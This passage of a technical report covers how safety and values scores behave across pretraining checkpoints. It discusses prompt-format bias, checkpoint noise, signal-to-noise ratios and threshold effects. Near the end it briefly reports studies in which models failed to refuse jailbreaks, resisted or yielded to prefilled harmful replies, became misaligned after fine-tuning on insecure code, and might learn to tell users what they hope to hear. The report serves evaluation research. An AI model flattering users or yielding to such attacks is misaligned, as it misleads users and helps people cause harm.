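The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of options, and four options already have 24. Zheng and colleagues therefore rotate the list so that each answer appears once under each letter, which takes only four runs. They also propose estimating the letter bias from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and removing it from the scores on the rest.

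### Letters suit some tasks and cloze suits others

Cloze scoring avoids order bias by leaving the options out of the prompt, but the best format depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung et al., 2026) compared letter and cloze scoring on 22 models and eight benchmarks. Without worked examples, letter scoring gave average accuracy 24 to 36 points higher on the two ARC science tests, MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Cloze scoring did better on the three tasks that involve continuing or completing a text, by 36 points on HellaSwag, 18 on PIQA and 8 on WinoGrande. Worked examples narrowed these gaps, but even ten often failed to close them.

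The size of the gaps partly reflects the prompts. The models in this comparison averaged only 39.7% on CommonsenseQA with cloze scoring. The older base models that Gu and colleagues tested averaged 65.3% with the same per-token rule, but their prompts included five worked examples and an "Answer:" line. The direction of the preference is probably more reliable than its size.

The wording of a safety item may be a poor guide to which format suits it. For example, an item that continues a story about an AI assistant looks like a cloze task, while one that asks which of two actions is better looks like a letter task. Lee and colleagues sorted questions by their grammar, then trained a classifier to choose a format for each question accordingly. On eight of nine benchmarks, this gave lower average accuracy than using the better format for every question, and on OpenBookQA it was 17 points lower.

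A classifier trained on the models' own results did better, with average gains of 6 to 7 points on the three continuation tasks. But its input included the position of the correct answer, so it may partly have learned which format favours which answer. Values items have no correct answer to train on, so a safety tester couldn't use this method directly.

### Wording and forced choices in values tests

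The best evidence on values items comes from post-trained models. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models a questionnaire of 62 political propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They worded the opening question in ten ways, for instance asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the propositions depending on the wording, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

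They also asked both models to write about each proposition and take a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed in most of its written answers. No proposition went from disagreement to agreement. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to have made the models more likely to agree, and averaging over ten multiple-choice prompts wouldn't have removed that bias.

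Most earlier studies with this questionnaire instructed the models to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, the share of valid choices ranged from 0% to 76% across the ten models they tested. Letter scoring can't show how often a model fails to give a valid choice, because it records a choice on every item.

The instruction also affects how well letter scores match written answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read eight small tuned models' written answers to exam questions. Agreement between the answers people identified and the models' most probable letters, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.75 with no format instruction and 0.94 when the prompt asked for a fixed answer format.

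*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five large models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A study using only one format could easily have mistaken the format's effect for a cultural leaning.

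Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again showed unequal preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" in 100% of the comparisons when a neutral answer was available. The forced choice may have detected a real but slight leaning that matters only as a tie-breaker, but it couldn't distinguish that from a strong conviction.

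Base checkpoints may depend on wording even more, and not all of that dependence is error. Rewording a prompt can change the kind of document it resembles, and therefore whose answer the model predicts. For example, a checkpoint could correctly predict different answers from a survey respondent and a blogger. Colons and option order rarely give any information about the speaker, so this explanation seldom applies to them.

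### Sensitivity can change during training

Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU and found that its letter scores stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores were already informative. On a values test, the letter scores of such an early checkpoint would reflect little except letter bias.

That bias may not stay constant either. Zheng and colleagues found that models of different sizes from the same family had different biases, even though they were trained on the same data. In the four-item example, suppose the safe option is always A and the bias changes from 1.5 towards A to 1.5 towards B. The score drops from 100% to 25%, although the leanings haven't changed.

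Choosing a prompt using the final checkpoint is risky. The prompt that works best there will probably resemble the question-and-answer material from midtraining, which the earlier checkpoints weren't trained on. They may do worse on this prompt than on another, so some of the improvement along the curve would come from the tester's choice of prompt. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, but they compared separate models, and checkpoints from one training run should have more in common.

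### Averaging over prompts or choosing the best one

Researchers testing ability often keep a model's best result. Gu and colleagues score each model in both the letter and cloze formats and use the higher score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, does the same. This makes sense when testing knowledge, since a model that reliably answers correctly in one format must have the knowledge. Gu and colleagues also considered averaging over their four prompt variants, but this changed scores by at most 1.4 points and took four times the compute.

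When an evaluation measures values, selecting the prompt with the safest score biases the result, as selecting a normalisation that way would. Suppose a checkpoint has a 50% chance of choosing the safe option on every item, and the tester tries ten prompts with 100 items each. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 58% by chance.

Averaging across prompts avoids this selection, but the average can rise between checkpoints only because the later one can use more of the prompts. For example, an early checkpoint might be able to use two of ten prompts, and a late one all ten. If both choose the safe option 80% of the time on prompts they can use and 50% of the time on the others, the average rises from 56% to 80%.

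An average also depends on which prompts the tester includes, and it hides how much scores differ between them. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across formats. That range depends on how many formats are tested. They estimate that going from ten to twenty would widen it by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used GPT-4o to write 12 templates that vary the instructions, the answer format and the way of requesting a response. A tester can't tell from the spread in scores across such templates which of these changes caused it.

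For a series of checkpoints, it is better to average over a fixed set of prompts and also publish the curve for each prompt. Tice and colleagues, for example, used eight prompts in *Alignment Pretraining*. The tester should choose the prompts before seeing any safety scores, much as Khan and colleagues recommend registering experiments in advance, and run each letter-scored prompt in both option orders at every checkpoint. If the score jumps under only one prompt, the tester should suspect the format first.

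## How much scores vary between neighbouring checkpoints

Suppose a base checkpoint gives harmful replies to 10% of requests, and the next one, saved a few billion tokens later, does so for 14%. The model's dispositions may have changed, but scores also vary for four other reasons.

| Source | What would differ in a repeat | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The tester writes other questions of the same kind | Yes |
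| Sampling | The same checkpoint writes other replies to the same questions | Yes, as do more samples per item |
| Seed and data order | The developer repeats the training run with other random choices | No |
| Checkpoint | The developer saves the model slightly earlier or later | No |

### Items and samples

With one reply per item, a rate p measured on n items has this standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

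For a 10% unsafe rate and 300 items, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.4 points. To pass the usual 5% significance test, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.8 points, so a rise from 10% to 14% isn't significant.

However, neighbouring checkpoints usually answer the same items, so much of this error cancels. The standard error of the difference then depends on how many items changed label, and is roughly the square root of that number, divided by n. A rise of 4 points is a net change of 12 items. If 12 items went from safe to unsafe and none went back, the standard error is 1.2 points, and chance doesn't explain the rise well. If 40 items became unsafe and 28 became safe, the standard error is 2.7 points, and chance could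 reasonably explain the rise. Testers should therefore keep the label of every item, not just the total.

In free generation, some of the error comes from random sampling. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that when the same prompt was run again, a model's decision to refuse flipped on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Most of these flips cancel out in the total. If 58 of 300 items each had a 50% chance of an unsafe response and the rest never changed, the unsafe rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Sampling each prompt several times reduces this further, and *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples.

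*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran a safety benchmark five times on the same models at a temperature of 0.7, and the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original. Because the amount of variation can differ between models, a tester should repeat the sampling at several checkpoints. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this variation because it doesn't involve sampling.

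### Variation that more items cannot remove

A training step adjusts the whole model, so it can push many items in the same direction at once. More items will then measure the push more precisely, but won't remove it:

variance of the score = item variance ÷ n + shared variance

Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With 300 items and a 10% unsafe rate, the total standard deviation is 2.0 points. With 3,000 items it falls to 1.1, and with 30,000 it is still 1.0.

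The Olmo 3 developers found that models swung between the majority answer and the minority one on yes-or-no benchmarks. Safety tests with two options can have the same problem. If the honest answer is "No" on 70% of the items in an honesty test, a checkpoint that can't tell honest answers from dishonest ones but always picks "No" scores 70%. If the next checkpoint always picks "Yes", it scores 30%. A larger test with the same proportion of "No" answers would show the same 40-point drop. Rewording half of the items so that "Yes" and "No" are honest equally often would give both checkpoints 50%.

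In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored random subsets of six benchmarks to test how much a larger benchmark helps. All six improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. The largest benchmark, with over 30,000 questions written by a language model, had the most checkpoint noise, more than a sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

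Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks are good enough to choose training data with. A developer typically trains small models on several candidate datasets and uses the best one for a large model. This works only if the benchmark ranks the small models as it would rank large ones. They define two quantities:

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores ÷ their mean

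signal = (highest final score − lowest final score) ÷ mean final score

Noise comes from a single training run, and signal from a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute. In symbols, if the checkpoint scores are m₁ to mₙ with mean m̄, and the models' final scores are s₁ to sₖ with mean s̄:

noise = √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² ÷ (n − 1)) ÷ m̄

signal = max |sᵢ − sⱼ| ÷ s̄

The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation across benchmarks in how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well.

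To compare the kinds of noise, the study trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting parameters, and ten only in the order of the training data. The study also scored the last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training at 1 billion parameters, the highest and lowest accuracies on ARC-Challenge differed by 1.7 points.

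Benchmarks whose scores varied more over the last checkpoints of a run usually also varied more between runs with different starting parameters (R² of 0.82), between runs with different data orders (0.86) and between neighbouring checkpoints over the whole run (0.95). A developer who has only one run can therefore still find out which benchmarks are likely to vary more between runs. The amounts may differ, so a variation of 1 point between checkpoints doesn't imply a variation of 1 point between runs.

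Both definitions divide by a mean, so they need some care when applied to safety scores. Suppose one model's last five checkpoints choose the safe answer 88%, 90%, 91%, 89% and 92% of the time, and five comparable models end at 78%, 84%, 87%, 90% and 96%.

| Score reported | Noise | Signal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe answers | 0.018 | 0.21 | 11.8 |
| Share of unsafe answers | 0.158 | 1.38 | 8.8 |

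The noise is nine times as large in the second row, although the data are the same. The problem is worse for margins, because their mean can be zero. For a safety score, the plain standard deviation is a better measure of noise.

### Continuous scores and averages

Accuracy depends on which answer scores highest, so a tiny change in probability can switch an item between correct and incorrect. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy and similar scores with the bits per byte of the correct answer, which changes gradually. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models.

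| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 11.8 | 14.9 |

The biggest gains were on tasks that such small models can barely do, where accuracy is mostly noise. Dataset rankings based on small models also became more reliable on 90% of the benchmarks. But on some benchmarks, bits per byte made it harder to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models. On the reading benchmark SQuAD, the prediction error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

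A safety tester shouldn't simply adopt bits per byte, because on a refusal it partly measures how well the model predicts English in general. The margin, which is also continuous, at least compares the refusal's log-likelihood with that of a harmful reply.

Averaging the scores of several checkpoints also reduces noise. Heineman and colleagues averaged over the last few checkpoints of each model, which raised the share of dataset pairs that small and large models ranked the same way from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. It also improved predictions of the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 20 of the 30. At almost every training step, a moving average predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint did.

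If the noise is independent across checkpoints, averaging five of them divides its standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. But a moving average over five checkpoints also turns a sudden 10-point jump into five steps of 2 points, so a tester looking for sudden shifts needs to plot the raw scores as well.

### A gain at one checkpoint

A single checkpoint can even reverse a finding. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn better after a short warm-up on artificial data, such as sequences of nested brackets. One of its tests was BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one. Cloze safety items have much the same form.

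For one 500-million-parameter model, the bracket warm-up raised the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training, it lowered the score by 0.28 points, and it raised the score at only two of the six. In half of the 12 comparisons between models with and without the warm-up, the effect on BLiMP at the final checkpoint was in the opposite direction to the average effect across checkpoints. For the average score on ten capability benchmarks, the two effects were in the same direction in every comparison.

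Scores varied even more in longer runs. A warmed-up 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% on BLiMP after 63 billion tokens, 79.5% after 84 billion and 64.4% after 100 billion. Its capability average rose steadily over the same period, from 55.2% to 59.1%. Anyone who looked only at the last BLiMP score would have thought the model had lost much of its grammar.

The warm-up's effect varied much more across checkpoints on some kinds of items than on others. Its standard deviation averaged 5.7 points on items about meaning, such as the use of quantifiers, and 0.9 on items about syntax. Related items probably moved together, and if so, adding more of the same kind would have done little to reduce the noise. A safety tester should likewise plot each category of harm separately, since one unstable category can move the total.

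### Repeating the training run

Averaging over checkpoints can't remove variation between training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed in their starting parameters and in how the training documents were shuffled and packed together.

Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs, but their answers to individual questions often differed. From about step 10,000 of 143,000, agreement between runs was around 0.5 on Cohen's kappa. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, this means two runs give the same answer to only about 62% of the questions. A safety test's total score may therefore be fairly reproducible, while its result on any one item, such as the phishing request, is a poor guide to another run's result.

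Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy. A developer with only one run couldn't have known that such a drop was unusual.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations changed less between checkpoints late in training, roughly in line with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. Scores are probably steadier then too, so noise measured on the last checkpoints may underestimate the noise in earlier ones.

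The best figures on how seeds affect safety come from post-trained models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 1-billion-parameter base models trained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and measured how often the 150 resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the dataset's share is 12% to 70%), but a developer who compares two datasets with one run each could easily mistake a difference between runs for an effect of the data.

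*ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters, reports a similar problem on a smaller scale. In one test of whether the model would resist a wrong number stated by the user, three seeds of the same training recipe resisted on 21 to 29 of 36 items. With so few items, each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so much of the 22-point range could come from the items rather than the seeds.

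### Which formats rise steadily

Letter scores are not very informative for early checkpoints (see the previous section), which also makes their curves less steady. Luan and colleagues measured the effect with their method BOSE (Base model Oriented Systematic Evaluation), which scores multiple-choice questions in a cloze format they call fill-in-the-blank. They used 96 checkpoints of models with 1 and 2 billion parameters and computed Kendall's rank correlation between the score and the number of training tokens. A correlation of 1 means the score rose at every checkpoint.

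| Benchmark | 1B, options listed | 1B, fill-in-the-blank | 2B, options listed | 2B, fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.637 | 0.845 | 0.795 | 0.834 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 0.754 | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.893 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.382 | 0.778 | 0.603 | 0.874 |

Scores rose more steadily with the fill-in-the-blank format in five of the six comparisons. The exception was CMMLU at 2 billion parameters, where listing the options already worked very well.

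BOSE's results were more mixed for free generation, where it uses the worked examples and light template described earlier. On the Chinese version of the mathematics benchmark MGSM, the correlation fell from 0.375 to 0.234 for the smaller model but rose from 0.376 to 0.617 for the larger one. On Minerva Math, it fell from 0.264 to 0.089 for the smaller model and from 0.296 to 0.200 for the larger one. Luan and colleagues suggest that some of the benchmarks were too hard for such small models.

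This measure is less useful for choosing a safety format, because honesty may not rise during training. The average size of the change between neighbouring checkpoints is a better measure, because it doesn't assume the score should rise.

### The little that is known about safety tests

Almost all of these figures come from capability tests. One of the few examples from a safety test involves a Hindi translation of TruthfulQA. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) scored ten benchmarks about every 10 billion tokens while training a 0.6-billion-parameter Hindi model. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 1 point on average between successive checkpoints. TruthfulQA scores fluctuated without tracking training progress, so they dropped that benchmark, along with three others.

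Scores on the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark fluctuated in the original Pythia work, and it was unclear whether the models or the benchmark were unstable. Van der Wal and colleagues used ten runs per model size and again found large variation on tests of gender bias, which they attribute to small benchmarks and poor items. They also saw a sudden shift towards male words between steps 100 and 1,000, when the models were starting to learn grammatical gender. The shift appears in the median across runs, so chance variation in a single run can't explain it, but a scoring artefact could.

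None of this work reports the checkpoint noise of a refusal test on base models, so developers have to measure it themselves. They can score checkpoints from a period without a clear trend and take the standard deviation of the scores. Five checkpoints are too few, because if the noise is independent and normally distributed, the estimate falls within 20% of the true value only about 42% of the time, compared with 78% for 20 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues report 44% and 98% for ARC-Challenge, but the 98% figure is too optimistic because they drew the smaller sets from the same 30 checkpoints whose standard deviation they used as the true value.

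### The largest step in a long series

People who plot a score across training tend to notice the largest jump, but noise alone can produce a large one. Suppose a developer scores 50 checkpoints with no trend, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two neighbours then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. The largest of 49 draws from a normal distribution, ignoring the sign, is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so the largest of the 49 differences will be about 2.5 × 1.4σ = 3.5σ.

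With noise of 1.7 points, this is a jump of about 6 points between two neighbouring checkpoints, even though the model's dispositions have not changed. The 4.8-point threshold from the earlier calculation is meant for one comparison chosen in advance. Applied to all 49 steps, it would produce two or three false alarms on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at about 5% would require a threshold of about 4.6σ, or 8 points.

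Later checkpoints also help show whether a large step in the score was caused by noise. If it was, the score usually returns to its earlier level at the next checkpoint. If the score stays at the new level for ten checkpoints, noise is an unlikely explanation, though a threshold in the scoring method can also produce a lasting jump.

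## Sudden shifts produced by thresholds and exact matching

A safety score can jump and stay at its new level even though the model changed only gradually. This happens when the scoring method turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, by checking which of two answers is more probable, requiring an exact string, or applying a cutoff to a judge's grade.

### Choosing the likelier answer

Most log-likelihood tests count an item as safe if its margin is above zero. Suppose the margins across items follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then:

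share of safe choices = Φ(μ ÷ σ)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. The table shows the share of safe choices as the mean margin gradually rises during training.

| Mean margin | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2% | 21% | 42% |
| −0.2 | 16% | 34% | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.2 | 84% | 66% | 54% |
| +0.4 | 98% | 79% | 58% |

A small drift from −0.2 to +0.2 takes the safe answer on a typical item from 0.82 to 1.22 times as probable as the unsafe one. A model that sampled between the two in proportion to their probabilities would choose the safe answer about 45% of the time before the drift and 55% after. The score, however, rises from 16% to 84% if σ is 0.2, and only from 46% to 54% if σ is 2.

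The spread of the margins depends largely on how the tester wrote the items. If all 300 are copies of the sales-report story with different names and companies, their margins will be close together and cross zero at nearly the same time. A test with varied scenarios has a wider spread, so the same drift changes the score more gradually.

The spread of the margins, σ, can also change during training. If the mean margin stays at −0.2 while σ shrinks from 2 to 0.2, the share of safe choices falls from 46% to 16%.

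The checkpoint at which the jump appears is also somewhat arbitrary. Changing the normalisation shifts the margins, and shifts them by similar amounts when the items are written from a template. Two testers who normalise differently could therefore find equally sharp jumps in the same training run, but at different checkpoints.

### Matching a fixed string

Some tests require the model to reproduce a particular text, such as a private email from its training data. If each token has probability p given the correct tokens before it, the chance of sampling all L tokens correctly is p^L.

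| Probability per token | Log-probability of a 30-token string | Success, 5 tokens | Success, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −3.2 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.92 | −2.5 | 66% | 8% |
| 0.94 | −1.9 | 73% | 16% |
| 0.96 | −1.2 | 82% | 29% |
| 0.98 | −0.6 | 90% | 55% |

The log-probability of the long string rises by about 0.6 at every step, while the success rate rises by 4 points at the first step and 25 at the last. Exact matching makes the success rate climb steeply, and a small test can make that climb look like a sudden jump from zero. When each token has a probability of 0.80, the success rate is 0.12%, so a tester with 300 such strings has about a 69% chance of recording no successes.

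Greedy decoding has an even sharper threshold. The model writes the string only if every token in it is the most probable one at its position, so the item scores zero as long as any token is less probable than an alternative.

### A judge's cut-off

Suppose a judge grades each reply to a phishing request from 0 to 10 for how much it would help a criminal, and the tester counts replies graded 7 or higher as harmful. Within each checkpoint, the grades are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises by one point per checkpoint.

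| Mean grade | Harmful, cut-off at 5 | Harmful, cut-off at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | 84% | 16% |
| 7 | 98% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 84% |

By the time the mean grade reaches 6, most of the change has happened if the cut-off is 5, but most is still to come if it is 7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses a binary score in general form as the probability that some continuous quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. In the margin example, Z is the margin and τ is 0, and here Z is the grade and τ is 7.

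A judge that answers only "harmful" or "not harmful" still applies a cut-off, which is implicit in the wording of its prompt. Two of the judge prompts described earlier differed on whether vague or partial help counts as harmful, so one effectively set a lower cut-off than the other. With these two prompts, the same gradual change could appear to happen at different checkpoints.

### The case that metrics create the jumps

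Researchers have argued about these effects mostly in connection with abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, developers may get no warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps in performance come from the metric. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the larger sizes. The number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly as model size increased. When they added test questions, even the smallest models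 scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, using an earlier list of its emergent abilities. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match or choosing the most probable option, though this figure would be stronger evidence if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those metrics. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the choice of option with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also created jumps on purpose, using small networks trained to compress and reconstruct images. The networks improved steadily with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

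The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim, because the arithmetic experiment covers only two tasks and four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters with large gaps in between.

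The follow-up paper *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a multiple-choice score loses its smooth relationship with training compute. The study covers twelve benchmarks and five model families, including checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further, and using the Brier score did not restore them.

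Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right. If a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model gets it wrong. As compute increased, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together, but the probability on the incorrect options could differ by orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct one.

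For a safety test, this means that a smooth curve for the refusal's log-probability alone wouldn't show that the margin also changed smoothly.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) compared task performance with pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters from scratch and scored a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of mathematics, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, and then began to improve.

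Du and colleagues still found the tipping point when they repeated the MMLU and Chinese exam tests with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score started improving earlier, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect learning. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always gives A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75, although neither does better than chance. A checkpoint's Brier score can therefore improve just because the checkpoint loses its bias towards A.

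This is a good objection to relying on the Brier score, though Du and colleagues found that performance began to improve late and then climbed gradually after the tipping point, rather than jumping. On the exam questions, the late start might also reflect the models learning to answer with letters.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence of a real divide in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, only one of which could handle the longer numbers. To check whether exact matching had created the clusters, they replaced it with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the runs still formed two clusters.

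They found the same thing in a language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The copies split into two clusters by accuracy. One ended near 0% because it failed to use the answer format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. The negative log-likelihood also split into clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). In copies trained with 5% MMLU questions, this continuous score revealed clusters that were not visible in accuracy.

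Their third experiment is closer to a test of dispositions. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler one based on word order. On new sentences that distinguished the two rules, most six-layer models always followed the grammatical rule, while some never did. Training data about honest assistants might similarly fit more than one rule, such as "tell the truth" and "say what the user hopes to hear", and two training runs on that data could produce models that follow different rules.

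According to Zhao and colleagues, the chance that a run succeeds rises gradually with model size. If a developer trains one model per size, a jump between two sizes may only mean that the smaller model fell in the cluster of failed runs and the larger one in the cluster of successful runs. But these comparisons use finished runs, so they don't show whether a single model changes suddenly during training.

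### Jumps within a single training run

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for sudden changes in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers, followed by most of the same sequence again, and must predict the next number. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of this rise varied between runs. It usually came earlier in larger models, and in some of the smaller ones it never happened.

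A sudden rise in probability isn't conclusive evidence of a sudden change in the model, even though probability is continuous. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer starts at −8 and rises by 1 per checkpoint. The probability is still below 2% after four checkpoints, then climbs to 5%, 14% and 37% over the next three. This looks like a sudden breakthrough on a plot of probability, but a plot of log-probability would show a straight line.

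However, Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence than the plot. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. In the checkpoint just before the jump, they replaced the patterns in 16 attention heads with those from the checkpoint just after it, and this recovered most of the improvement. So the jump did correspond to an identifiable change inside the model, at least for simple tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

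*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Olmo 3's pretraining checkpoints on prompts in which a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the worked examples are sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model must then solve a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

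This test has the kind of uniform items that turn a small drift into a large jump. But Wen and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one, and still saw sudden swings. If those two answers share all the probability, a drift in the margin from −0.2 to +0.2 moves this difference only from −0.1 to +0.1. For the difference to move from −0.9 to +0.9, the margin must move from about −2.9 to +2.9. A slight drift across zero therefore can't produce large swings in this difference.

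The swings also did not look like ordinary instability, since scores on ten common datasets were steady over the same training run and one further training step barely changed the probabilities. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The intermediate checkpoint did behave differently on this prompt, although a drop that disappears at the next checkpoint is usually a sign of noise.

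Some of the tests measure properties more relevant to safety. In one, the model sees examples of obviously true or false claims, then judges surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance again rose and fell abruptly. In another, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The same training made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely.

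The differences could also persist after post-training. Wen and colleagues chose a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. They gave both the same assistant training, then attacked them by writing the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The first model resisted 53% of these attacks and the second 21%. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but the result doesn't depend on how the original tests were scored.

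A checkpoint can follow one misleading pattern but not another that seems much the same, so a single swing isn't enough to show that the model's general character has changed. Scores on different datasets within the same kind of test were often weakly correlated across checkpoints. In a test where the examples reverse the usual labels, the correlation was only 0.43 even between two collections of film reviews.

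### "Smooth under another metric" does not mean "not real"

If the share of safe choices jumps between two checkpoints while the mean margin rises smoothly, the smooth rise is good evidence that the model's average leaning changed gradually. The jump could still be real, because the way people use the model may also have a threshold.

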